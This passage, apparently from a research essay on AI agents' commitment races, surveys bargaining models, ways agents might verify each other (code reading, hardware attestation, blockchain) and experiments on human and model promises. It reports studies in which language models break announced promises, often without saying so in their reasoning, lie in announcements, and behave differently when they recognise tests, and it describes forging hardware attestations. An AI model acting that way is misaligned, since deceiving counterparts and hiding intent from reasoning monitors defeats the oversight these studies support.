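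With more than two parties, whether bargaining is efficient can depend on the voting rule. In Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2025), each player can declare before every round that it will reject any proposal giving it less than a chosen amount, and the declaration binds with a fixed probability. If agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations bind often enough and the group is small enough. Under any majority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because a majority can make a deal without a player that has bound itself to an aggressive demand. Groups of AI agents could use majority rule for the same protection, but two agents bargaining alone could not, because both must accept any agreement.

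### How people use commitments they cannot break

Almost all of these models assume that agents will demand as much as they can get. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested this assumption on people in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

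The students played one of three versions. The first was the ordinary ultimatum game. In the second, the responder committed to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players committed to minimum shares at the same time, and both saw the result before the proposer made an offer. In the second version, a selfish responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 it would get anyway. When both can commit, many outcomes are possible in theory. Chlaß and Miettinen narrow these down and predict that the proposer won't commit, because it can adapt its offer, and that the responder will again take 10.

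No responder committed to 10. Their average commitment was about 6.4 euros, just above an even split. When both could commit, proposers also committed, and by the last rounds nearly everyone on both sides had committed to 5 or 6 euros. Commitments also made agreement more likely. By the end, pairs agreed more often than in the ultimatum game, by about 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and about 26 points when both could. Almost no money went to waste in the late rounds of either version.

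Chlaß and Miettinen explain this mainly by reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. A responder who commits to half blocks a greedy offer but leaves the proposer a fair share, so the proposer has little reason to retaliate. AI agents trained on human behavior might respond the same way, while agents that only maximise their own payoff would not. The students also needed practice. They had 16 attempts, and when both could commit, the rate of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points a round. Agents in a high-stakes first encounter would not get that much practice.

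The experiment provides little evidence about unreliable or unverifiable commitments, because every commitment was visible and nobody could break one. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, this corresponds to a *q* of 100 per cent. The experiment is, however, evidence against the assumption that bargainers who can bind themselves will try to take everything.

In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, each responder chose a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for accepting less, and the proposer saw both. A responder with a minimum of 6 and a penalty of 3 would still accept 5, because that leaves 2 after the penalty and refusing leaves nothing. With a penalty of 6, the same responder would refuse, because accepting would mean a loss of 1. Proposers offered more to responders whose penalties were large enough to rule out accepting less, yet many responders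 chose weak penalties. Weak penalties reduce the harm when the two sides' demands are incompatible, because the responder can still back down.

Proposers could also commit, and Chen and colleagues varied whether responders learned this before making their own commitment. Responders behaved the same either way. But in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, responders made fewer ambitious demands when proposers could also commit. The models assume that agents weigh the risk of a clash before they bind themselves, but these results suggest that people do so only some of the time.

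## Why partly checkable claims produce conflict

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, conflict breaks out when two agents both succeed in binding themselves. It can also break out when only one side makes a claim and both sides reason correctly, if the other side has only an error-prone way to check the claim.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a game in which a claimant takes a share of something valuable and a responder gets a noisy signal of the share's size. The responder then either accepts the claim or contests it, and a contest leaves both with nothing. One of Wolitzky's examples is China's construction on contested islands in the South China Sea, where the United States must decide whether to respond without being sure whether an installation is civilian or military. Another is a regulator deciding whether to shut a factory without knowing how much it will pollute.

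The claimant in this game can demand more than the whole surplus, which would leave a responder that accepts worse off than if it had fought. Ordinary bargaining models leave out such demands because a responder that saw one would always refuse it, but a responder that can't see the demand clearly might accept it by mistake.

### Why the responder must sometimes refuse

Suppose the two sides are dividing 10. If the responder accepts regardless of the reading, the claimant will take 12 and the responder will lose 2. If the responder is sure that the claimant has taken less than 10, it gains by accepting even after an alarming reading, so the claimant can again safely take more. If the responder is sure that the claimant has taken more than 10, it refuses every time.

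In equilibrium, the responder will therefore accept only a claim of exactly 10. Accepting and refusing then both bring the responder 0, so it is willing to refuse after high readings, even though it knows that the true claim is 10 and that a high reading is only noise. Without the risk of refusal, the claimant would take more.

Both sides would gain if the claimant took slightly less and could prove it. Without proof, taking less reduces the risk of refusal by too little to be worthwhile. Wolitzky proves that cheap talk doesn't change this result, since every claimant would say it had taken only a little.

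### How often refusal happens

Let *F*(*s*|*x*) be the probability that the reading is no higher than *s* when the true claim is *x*, with the whole surplus counted as 1. If the responder accepts readings up to a cutoff *s\**, the claimant expects *x* × *F*(*s\**|*x*). Claiming slightly more brings a gain whenever the responder accepts, but makes acceptance less likely. The two effects must balance at a claim of 1, which gives the condition

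*F*(*s\**|1) + *Fₓ*(*s\**|1) = 0.

Here *Fₓ* is the rate at which the chance of acceptance changes as the claim rises, and it is negative. Among the equilibria in which the responder ever accepts, this one has the fewest refusals.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *θ*, the condition becomes φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) = *θ*. In this formula, *z* is the distance from the true claim to the cutoff in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area to its left. The solutions, with a surplus of 10, are:

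| Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of the surplus | Responder accepts readings up to | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 7.0 | 62% |

In the first row, the claimant's expected payoff is about 9.545. If the claimant took 9.9 instead of 10, the chance of acceptance would rise from 95.4 to 96.3 per cent, but the expected payoff would fall to 9.536.

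As the reading becomes exact, refusals disappear, and the claimant takes everything without a fight. If the reading carries no information, the responder refuses every time, because accepting would let the claimant demand anything. Conflict in this model therefore keeps rising as the check gets worse, and is highest when the check is uninformative.

The argument's weak point is that the responder doesn't care whether it accepts or refuses. Wolitzky offers two reasons to expect the cutoff rule anyway. This equilibrium approaches the ordinary bargaining outcome as the noise vanishes. It is also the only one that survives if the reading itself matters slightly to the responder, as when a factory's first month of emissions also helps to predict its second. But Wolitzky acknowledges that other small changes produce different outcomes. If how much the responder likes a deal varies at random, for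 example, the claimant may take as much as it can and win acceptance only from an unusually eager responder. The argument that refusals cannot vanish is more convincing than the exact percentages.

A large enough visible payment can solve the problem. Suppose the claimant can take at most 12 and openly pays the responder 2. Even the largest claim then leaves the responder no worse off than a fight would, so the responder can accept without checking the claim. An escrow deposit could do the same for AI agents, but only if it covers the most that an agent could secretly take.

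### Repeated claims and shared readings

If the two sides meet repeatedly, the outcome depends on whether the claimant also sees the responder's reading. If the claimant does see it, patient players can settle on a moderate claim. The responder contests any reading above an agreed line, and each contest carries some risk of permanent conflict. If the responder lets such a reading pass, permanent conflict is certain, because both sides can see that deterrence has failed. Wolitzky compares this to the "trip wires" that Schelling thought deterrence needed.

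When only the responder sees the reading, nobody else can tell whether the responder has let a violation pass. Wolitzky shows that if both sides base their strategies on public information, the claimant then takes everything whenever the responder might accept. Patient players can still make refusals rare, but the responder gains nothing from the relationship. A party that wants to deter aggressive claims may therefore do better by publishing what its checks find. Wolitzky notes that firms and governments often keep such findings private when hackers break into their systems.

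The outlook is worse if the first refusal starts a conflict that cannot end. The responder must refuse with some probability in every round, because otherwise the claimant would take as much as possible. Over enough rounds, the probability of conflict therefore approaches 100 per cent. If the probability of refusal were 1 per cent a round, for example, the agents would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding conflict for 100 rounds.

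Wolitzky also lets the two sides take turns making demands. Each side does better if its rival sees its demands clearly, and if it sees the rival's demands poorly. Schelling similarly observed in 1960 that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable by messages "cannot be deterred from his own commitment by the receipt of the other's". Wolitzky's modern example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive, which sends clear contracts and pays little attention to counteroffers.

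This gives each agent a reason to make its own claims easy to check and not to check its rival's. If neither can see the other's claims clearly, both do badly. When the noise is as large as the surplus and each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10 per cent, the responder accepts fewer than 10 per cent of demands, compared with 38 per cent when there is only one demand. The chance to make a counteroffer gives the responder more reason to refuse.

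### When the doubt is about whether the claimant can retreat

In Wolitzky's model, noise obscures the size of a demand. In a commitment race, the size is usually clear, but the responder is unsure whether the claimant can back down. A worthless check is less dangerous when the size is clear, because a responder that concedes in the game for dividing ten still knows it will get 2.

The main reasoning still holds if binding oneself lowers one's payoff. Suppose only A can claim to be bound, binding lowers A's payoff by 1, and A retreats if it is bluffing and B refuses to concede. B can check whether A is bound, but the check is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether A is bound or not. If B always conceded, A would do better by bluffing than by binding itself, and B would then want to hold out. So B must sometimes hold out when the check reports that A is not bound. Because some of those reports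 are wrong, B will sometimes hold out when A is in fact bound.

In the equilibrium that gives A the most, B always concedes after a report of "bound":

| Error rate of the check | A binds itself | B concedes after a report of "not bound" | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 78% | 2% |
| 25% | 90% | 60% | 9% |
| 35% | 85% | 9% | 27% |

Once the error rate passes about 36 per cent, binding no longer pays. The agents are then back in the game without believable commitments, where they clash 36 per cent of the time. As in Wolitzky's model, a better check means fewer clashes. (There is also an equilibrium in which B ignores the check altogether, as Bagwell's follower does.)

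The pattern reverses when both agents can bind themselves before either has checked the other. Take the race from the optimistic argument, in which binding is free, and add a check that errs equally often in both directions. If unbound agents concede whenever the check reports that their rival is bound, the results are:

| Error rate of the check | Each binds itself | Chance of a clash | Each expects |
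|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 53% | 2.35 |
| 10% | 67% | 50% | 2.48 |
| 25% | 61% | 46% | 2.71 |
| 50% (worthless) | No reason to | 36% | 3.20 |

Errors cause some clashes directly, because an unbound agent sometimes holds out against a bound one. But they prevent more clashes than they cause, because they also make binding less attractive. The optimistic argument is therefore right about this race, where each loss of accuracy slightly reduces conflict.

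Neither example makes a partial check worse than both a perfect check and a worthless one. That result would require a feature these games lack, such as agents who misjudge the error rate, or a stand-off long enough for agents to draw conclusions from each other's stubbornness.

### Imitating agents that never yield

An agent can easily say that it is bound, but holding out for days hurts it, so holding out can persuade a rival who would not believe the claim alone. Abreu and Gul built the standard model of this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Two players demand shares that add up to more than there is to divide. Each player has a small chance of being a type that never accepts less than its demand. Otherwise it is flexible, but it can imitate the unyielding type for as long as it likes.

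A flexible player could also lower its demand a little, but this would reveal that it is flexible. Abreu and Gul prove that, when both sides can make offers frequently, a player that reveals this does about as well as if it had conceded outright. The bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

Suppose each side demands 8 out of 10, so a side that concedes gets 2, and each hour of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 3 per cent. A side that waits an hour before conceding loses 3 per cent of 2, or 0.06. If its rival concedes first, it gets 8 instead of 2, a gain of 6. Each side is therefore willing to wait only if the other concedes with a probability of at least about 1 per cent an hour.

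A player's reputation is the probability that its rival assigns to its being unyielding. Since only flexible players concede, reputation grows by about 1 per cent of its current value each hour that a player holds out. Starting from 1 per cent, it reaches 10 per cent after 230 hours and certainty after about 460, by which time every flexible player has conceded. Half of the stand-offs end within 35 hours, but each flexible player still expects only 2, the same as if it had conceded immediately, so delay wastes more than 6 of the 10. The chance that both sides are unyielding, and never agree, is only one in 10,000.

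This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument. Nobody in the model can verify anything, and everyone knows almost all the stubborn players are pretending. The loss arises because a rival cannot ignore persistence the way it ignores a bare claim.

The model also gives players a reason to become known as slightly more likely to be unyielding. Suppose B's reputation starts at 4 per cent and A's at 1 per cent. Without an early concession, B's would reach 100 per cent first, and A would have no reason to hold out that long. In equilibrium, A gives way at the start three times in four. If it doesn't, its reputation jumps to 4 per cent and the two are level. B gets 8 if A gives way at the start and expects 2 if they end up level, so it expects 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 overall, instead of 2. A developer could gain a great deal by binding a few per cent of its agents, if rivals learned of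 it before its competitors did the same.

### Why rare unyielding types can mean quick agreement

Moderate demands do well in this model. Suppose A demands only 5 while B still demands 8, and both reputations start at 1 per cent. A is now offering B half of the surplus, so B loses more by waiting, and A must concede faster to keep B willing to wait. A's reputation therefore grows by 5 per cent an hour and B's by 2 per cent. This puts B so far behind that it concedes immediately 94 per cent of the time. If both reputations start at 0.01 per cent, B concedes immediately 99.6 per cent of the time, because the reputations take longer to build and the difference in growth rates has a larger effect.

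Delay therefore disappears as unyielding types become rare on both sides, unless the two reputations grow at exactly the same rate. Abreu and Gul find that if players can choose from many possible demands, the more patient side gets the larger share, and two equally patient sides split evenly. Wolitzky (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that this is the same division as in the classic alternating-offers model without unyielding types.

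This reassuring result depends on each unyielding type having a fixed demand, as in Abreu and Gul's model. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2022) lets unyielding types choose their initial demand, and finds that flexible players can then get any feasible payoff, even when unyielding types are rare. An AI agent that decides what to bind itself to is closer to the unyielding types in this second model.

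In studies of people, the imitation of obstinate types is better supported than the rest of the theory. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, put obstinate types into a laboratory version of the game and found that subjects mimicked them. In field data, strikes tend to be more common and longer when the parties are more uncertain about each other. But Wolitzky also reports in his notes that real bargainers compromise more than a war of attrition predicts, and that one side rarely concedes completely.

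Abreu and Gul's model is closer than Wolitzky's to the case of an agent claiming to be bound, because its players doubt whether an opponent can yield. But they don't choose whether to become unyielding, so the model covers pretending to be bound and not the decision to bind oneself. It also requires time to play out, so it doesn't fit two cars approaching a junction.

### Public reports about who is bound

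The closest model of a partly verifiable commitment adds a noisy public report on whether a player is unyielding. *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining* (Basak, 2024) finds that better reports don't reduce the waste if they cannot change which side is stronger. More information about the weaker side has no effect on average, and more information about the stronger side lowers the two sides' combined payoff.

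The example with reputations of 1 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B shows why. Without a report, A gives way immediately 75 per cent of the time. Suppose a report on B, the stronger side, will move B's reputation to either 2 or 6 per cent, with equal probability. A then gives way immediately 50 per cent of the time if B's reputation falls to 2 per cent and 83 per cent if it rises to 6, an average of 67 per cent. The average falls because a drop in B's reputation reduces A's chance of giving way by more than an equal rise increases it. The chance of a costly stand-off therefore rises from a quarter to a third, even though the report is accurate on average and everyone interprets it correctly. A report on A that was equally likely to move its reputation to 0.5 or 1.5 per cent would leave the average at 75 per cent.

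A report can help when the sides are evenly matched. If both reputations start at 1 per cent, neither side gives way immediately. If a report then moves B's to 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the side with the lower reputation gives way immediately about 42 per cent of the time. Partial checks can therefore help settle which side should yield, but they can also reopen that question when the parties had nearly settled it.

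In drawn-out disputes where one side already has a clear advantage, a somewhat informative check can be worse than no check, even when the agents know exactly how reliable it is. This result is the best formal support for the pessimistic view.

### Calling in a third party

Parties to a dispute can also turn to an outside process, such as a court, an arbitrator or a war. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, add this option to Abreu and Gul's model. Some players are "justified", meaning they never give in and the outside process will favour them over an unjustified rival. The others are bluffing. An earlier version, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, describes justified parties as having verifiable evidence that takes time to collect.

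In the main version, only A can issue a challenge. A justified A does so at the first suitable opportunity, while a bluffing A can do so at any time. B then either yields or lets the case go ahead. Suppose both demand 8 out of 10, a challenge costs A 1.8, defending against it costs B 1.2, and the court always rules against a bluffer.

If only justified players issued challenges, B would always yield, so others would start bluffing. B would always go to court if too many did. Early in the dispute, these pressures balance when 80 per cent of challenges are justified. An unjustified B gains 6 by exposing a bluffer, so defending brings an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which equals its cost. B must also defend often enough to make bluffing barely worthwhile. If B is 10 per cent likely to be justified, 70 per cent of challenges go to court, most of them brought by justified players. As in Wolitzky's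 model, some costly conflict is needed to limit bluffing.

Access to a court can help or harm a bluffer, because its rival also draws conclusions when the bluffer doesn't sue. Not suing is a sign of strength if bluffers would sue more often than justified players. If justified players would sue more often, it is a sign of weakness, and the bluffer's reputation grows more slowly. A bluffer can therefore benefit only if its initial reputation is high enough for many bluffs to be believable, but not so high that its rival would soon yield anyway.

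With very frequent access and the costs above, a bluffer never benefits. If challenging cost A only 0.6 and defending cost B 3, an equally patient bluffer would benefit when its initial reputation was between 50 and 90 per cent and B's was below 90. Low challenge costs and high defence costs thus favour bluffers. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the benefit disappears if bluffers, like justified players, must wait for opportunities to challenge.

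When justified types are rare, access to a court never makes the bluffer better off. The bluffer needs a long time to build its reputation, and during that time its rival can notice that it hasn't produced any evidence. If the two sides are otherwise equal and their demands are fixed, even infrequent opportunities to sue make A the weaker side, so A gives way almost immediately. The surplus is no longer lost to delay, but B gets 8 and A gets 2.

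If A can choose its demand, it can protect itself by asking for slightly less. The court then makes no difference unless opportunities to sue arise faster than delay erodes the deal. For example, if each hour of delay reduces the deal's value to both players by 3 per cent, a 9 per cent chance each hour of an opportunity to sue would reduce A's share from a half to about a quarter.

These results suggest a use for verification that doesn't reward commitment. If a bound agent could easily prove that it was bound, a rival could treat the absence of proof as evidence of bluffing. But a court rules on whether a claim is justified, not on whether the claimant can back down. An agent may be in the right and still be able to compromise, or it may be bound to an outrageous demand. An auditor that reads an agent's code and reveals whether it is bound fits the model better, and Ekmekci and Zhang mention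 auditors as one interpretation. In their main model, the third party identifies justified players without error, so the uncertainty is about who will call it in and when.

Promising to contest every challenge doesn't reliably reduce conflict either. Ekmekci and Zhang compare such a promise to joining a defence alliance. The promise deters bluffers, who would pay for a challenge and gain nothing, but it forces B into court against every justified challenger, including those it would rather settle with. B tends to benefit if its own reputation is low and lose if it is high, and total conflict can rise or fall.

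Delay can return when both sides can easily sue. In the example where each side concedes at 1 per cent an hour, this can happen when justified players on both sides would get chances to sue at a higher rate than that. A side's reputation may then not grow as it holds out, because its failure to sue makes it seem less likely to be justified. The 2021 version has equilibria in which negotiation can go on forever, even when justified types are very rare.

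## How well AI agents can check each other, and what overconfidence does

In most of the models so far, both sides know how reliable their information is. But an AI agent that inspects a rival may know only roughly how often its inspections are wrong. In the game for dividing ten, a small change in the error rate can reverse the best reply, so an agent that misjudges that rate can easily choose the wrong reply.

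### How a check changes the reply

Suppose 1,000 agents claim to be bound and 100 of them are. B's check recognises 95 per cent of bound agents and gives a false alarm for 2 per cent of bluffers. It identifies 113 agents as bound, 95 correctly and 18 wrongly. A positive result is right 84 per cent of the time, which is above the concession threshold of 75 per cent, so B should concede. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, 90 bluffers test positive. A positive result is then right only 51 per cent of the time, and B should hold out whatever the result. B's best reply to a positive result switches from conceding to holding out when the false-alarm rate rises above about 3.5 per cent.

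When a check is accurate enough for rivals to act on, agents again gain by binding themselves. With the 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a bound agent expects 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. A bluffer expects only 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.12, which is less than the 3.2 it would get by staying silent. Bluffing is better than binding when rivals believe both equally often, but with this check they believe a bound agent far more often. Agents therefore have a reason to bind themselves, and to do it before their rivals do.

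The race can also reinforce itself, because as more agents bind themselves, a larger share of claims are true and a weaker check becomes worth following. Once 24 per cent of claimants are bound, B should concede after a positive result even if the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

When a clash would be disastrous, however, a check is mainly useful for showing when agents can resist. If a clash leaves each side with −92, B should concede to anyone who is more than 6 per cent likely to be bound. Without a check, each of the 1,000 claimants is 10 per cent likely to be bound, so B would concede to them all. A negative result from the better check lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent, and B should then hold out. Most of the harm from the check's errors therefore comes from bound claimants it fails to detect.

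### When an agent misjudges its own check

Suppose B thinks its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent when it is actually 10. B concedes to all 185 agents that test positive and gets 370 in total. If it had held out against them, it would have won 8 from each of the 90 bluffers, or 720. B's mistake rewards the bluffers, but it also avoids a clash with the 95 agents that are bound. The greater harm may come later, because conceding also rewards agents for binding themselves. If B had known the true error rate, it would have resisted everyone, and no agent would have gained by binding itself.

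Trusting negative results too much is more dangerous. Suppose each side again loses 92 in a clash, 20 of every 100 claimants are bound, and the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. B believes its check detects 95 per cent of bound agents, so it expects to average 6.7 by holding out after a negative result. If the check actually detects only 60 per cent, about 8 of the 86 claimants that test negative are bound. Holding out then gives B an average of −1.3, while conceding would give it 2. B clashes with 8 of every 100 claimants instead of the 1 it expected.

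Too little trust in a check can also cause clashes. In the first example, suppose the false-alarm rate really is 2 per cent but B thinks it is 10. B then disregards its positive results and clashes with 95 bound agents that its check had correctly identified.

The errors compound when both sides make them. Suppose two agents must each decide whether to bind themselves to demanding 8 before they can check each other. An unbound agent accepts 2 if its check reports that the rival is bound, and otherwise insists on half. Two unbound agents then get 5 each on average. Binding can beat an even split only if the rival's check recognises at least 62.5 per cent of bound agents, since 0.625 × 8 = 5. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate throughout, the results are:

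| Bound agents the check recognises | What both agents believe | Each binds itself | Chance of a clash | Each gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 95% | 58% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 60% | Never | 0% | 5 |
| 60% | 95% | 58% | 53% | 2.4 |

In the last row, both agents bind themselves because they expect their rival to notice, but the rival often doesn't. About 33 per cent of encounters are clashes between two bound agents, and another 20 per cent are between a bound agent and one that failed to recognise the commitment. A check that agents overrate is therefore worse than a perfect check, and also worse than a worthless one, which would give them no reason to bind themselves. The pessimistic view predicts this result, which doesn't require either agent to be reckless.

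The result depends on the agents' habit of splitting evenly and on the error going unnoticed. Agents that expected to clash in 36 per cent of encounters but clashed in 53 per cent would eventually revise their estimate, but not before their first encounter. Underestimating the check would be harmless here. If both agents thought it recognised only 60 per cent of bound agents when it actually recognised 95 per cent, neither would bind itself and they would never clash.

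An agent can misread even a correct result, because a check shows whether a rival can back down, not whether it will. Suppose two bluffers without the habit of splitting evenly each learn that the other is not bound by a commitment. They are then playing the ordinary game, where each should hold out 60 per cent of the time. If each instead takes the result as proof that the other will back down, both hold out and they clash every time.

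### Reading code and running tests

How often a check goes wrong depends on what the agent can inspect. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* groups the methods by where trust comes from: agents that are transparent to each other, a powerful arbiter, a network of agents that vouch for one another, or a device simple enough for anyone to understand. It also discusses delegating a negotiation to an agent with different goals, which moves the problem to verifying the delegate.

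Reading a program works best when the commitment is a short rule in ordinary code, such as "reject any offer below 8". Most of what a modern AI system does depends on the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. The post suggests that advanced systems might be as opaque to each other as human brains are, or more so, because people at least share an evolutionary history. It notes that researchers still struggle to explain the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons. A reader objected that scientists have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, whereas an AI could hand over all its weights. The reader thought examining a network might be easier than hiding intentions in it.

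Another reader proposed that two agents exchange copies and that each run the other's copy in invented situations, including some that offer a chance to betray, to see what it does. The number of tests is a minor problem, because an agent that gives way 3 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of holding out through 100 tests. The larger problem is that the tests may not resemble the real confrontation. In *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) list evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the obstacles to establishing what a model believes.

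A model may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to being tested. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran simulated nuclear crises between three language models. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and lost every one it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won three quarters of the time. A rival that had run a thousand open-ended tests would have been wrongly confident that GPT-5.2 would also hold back as a deadline approached.

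### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets one machine prove to another which program it is running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, which computes a fingerprint of the code. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware uses a secret key to sign a statement containing the fingerprint, and anyone who knows what fingerprint to expect can check the statement remotely.

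In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this to prove that a public safety filter had processed an agent's response, while keeping the agent private. They simulated cheating by changing the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Delays rose by about a third on average, and the hourly cost of the machine rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents.

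A similar design could prove that an agent is bound by a commitment. A developer could wrap its agent in public code that blocks any deal worth less than 8, and a rival could confirm that this code was running. Jin and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't show how well the filter works. The filter they tested recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a malicious developer could study the public code to find ways around it. These weaknesses matter less for a commitment, because a numerical limit is much easier to enforce than a ban on harmful content.

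It is harder to check everything outside the wrapper. The developer might have a second agent with authority to accept a worse deal, or might switch off the first agent and start one without the limit. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that trust has to cover the model, the tools and any other agents involved, as well as the agent's own code. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks the model, tools and instructions before an agent runs, but does not recheck the agents that a request later reaches in another organisation. One of those agents could have authority to accept the worse deal.

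The code must also stay in place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses rules that depend on software staying on a chip continuously, and suggests randomly timed queries or electricity meters to detect whether the software has been swapped. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job, as well as which code it runs. That would help with routine work, but the action that matters for a commitment is the refusal to back down, which a rival can observe only once the stand-off has begun.

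Attackers with physical access can forge the proof. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It cost under $1,000 and used largely second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could sign statements about programs that were not running in any protected area. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. *πCreds* (2026) likewise describes key extraction as practical and says it completely invalidates the guarantee.

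In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel still does not promise that its hardware will withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a guarded data centre and trusts its operator, but it is poorly suited to a commitment race, where the agent's developer may own the machine and has the most to gain from a forgery. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify where a machine is or accept only listed processors. Even then, a rival must trust the chip maker, because nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations for a fake machine (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

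In the game for dividing ten, suppose 10 per cent of claimants are bound and all of them can prove it. B should stop conceding to claimants with proof once more than about 3.7 per cent of bluffers have forged that proof. Attestations support a commitment race if almost nobody can forge them, but if a hobbyist can, they may soon be little more convincing than a bare claim. The danger is greatest between these extremes, if agents keep trusting the hardware after their rivals have learned to defeat it.

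### Arbiters and blockchain contracts

Agents that can't verify each other might rely on a third party that can. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* imagines agents jointly building a much more capable system to examine each of them and vouch for their intentions. Building it together would keep any single agent from easily biasing it. But the post doubts that greater ability alone would let the system read a complex mind, and expects it to rely partly on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behavior. The system would also be expensive, and agents would pay for it only while there were enough valuable deals to make. Jin and colleagues observe that today's platforms share no universally trusted auditor.

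A chain of trust is an alternative that takes less effort. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they share a history, B can vouch for C to A. But reliability falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each link is right 90 per cent of the time and every link must hold, a chain of three links is right about 73 per cent of the time, which is below B's concession threshold.

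A contract on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, is closer to Schelling's bet on the price of a house. It can hold an agent's deposit and destroy it if the agent accepts less than 8, and no third party can release the agent for a modest sum. Anyone can read the terms and see the deposit. But the contract reacts only to what is recorded on the ledger, so the agent might accept less than 8 off the ledger, or the rival might compensate it for the lost deposit.

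*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, describes a system that combines the two methods, with the hardware attesting which code is running and the ledger recording what was done. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes a standard with public registries for an agent's identity, its reputation and the validation of its work. Such records could make it harder for agents to escape a history of bluffing, if they can't easily start again under a new name. A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested that an agent could use a blockchain to bind itself to one particular neural network, so that a rival would need to verify only that network. This could work for actions that the ledger controls, such as payments, but is much less convincing for actions in the physical world.

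The post also argues that, except for those made by simple automatic devices, threats are harder to verify than promises, because the target of a threat doesn't want to take part in a burdensome process that would make the threat believable. Attestation may widen that exception. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a user needed about 5 milliseconds to verify a proof, so a target could no longer object that checking was too much trouble, though it could still refuse to check.

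### What models do with their own promises

Agents can make false claims of commitment without intending to deceive anyone. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models promise things that their software cannot do, such as sending a reminder tomorrow when the program runs only if the user writes to it. They sent 293 requests of this kind to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no description of their limits, 45.9 per cent of responses failed. Most of the failures were impossible promises, and the rest were false claims to have done something. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses, although it also judged its own answers.

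Nothing in the requests rewarded a false promise, so the failures look more like mistakes than bluffs. A rival could expose many similar mistakes without detecting a lie, by checking whether the agent has any means of binding itself. Even with a scheduling tool, the smaller models failed to call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. An agent with a real commitment device might likewise announce a commitment and never switch the device on.

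Tang and colleagues' automated checker is itself imperfect. Compared with human labels, it found 92 per cent of the failures, but only 69 per cent of the responses it flagged were failures. The 69 per cent would be lower in a sample where failures were rarer. Similarly, a positive result is weaker evidence that an agent is bound when few of the agents claiming to be bound actually are. Because Tang and colleagues had measured the checker's error, they could allow for it and conclude that at least 31.5 per cent of the smaller models' responses failed, even if every disputed flag was a false alarm.

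Models also abandon promises they could keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned nine models public promises in six one-off games and let them choose their actions privately. The models broke the promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Most of the models usually did not mention in their written reasoning that they were breaking it, so a rival that searched the reasoning for signs of deceit would have missed many cases. But because the researchers assigned the promises, the experiment measures how readily models drop a stated position, not how often they choose to bluff.

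In a second experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) had models write their own announcements. They put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, each model recorded a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. Llama broke 98.6 per cent of its announcements in one game and 10.2 per cent in another, while Claude's rate ranged from zero to 61.9 per cent across the games. Where models broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would.

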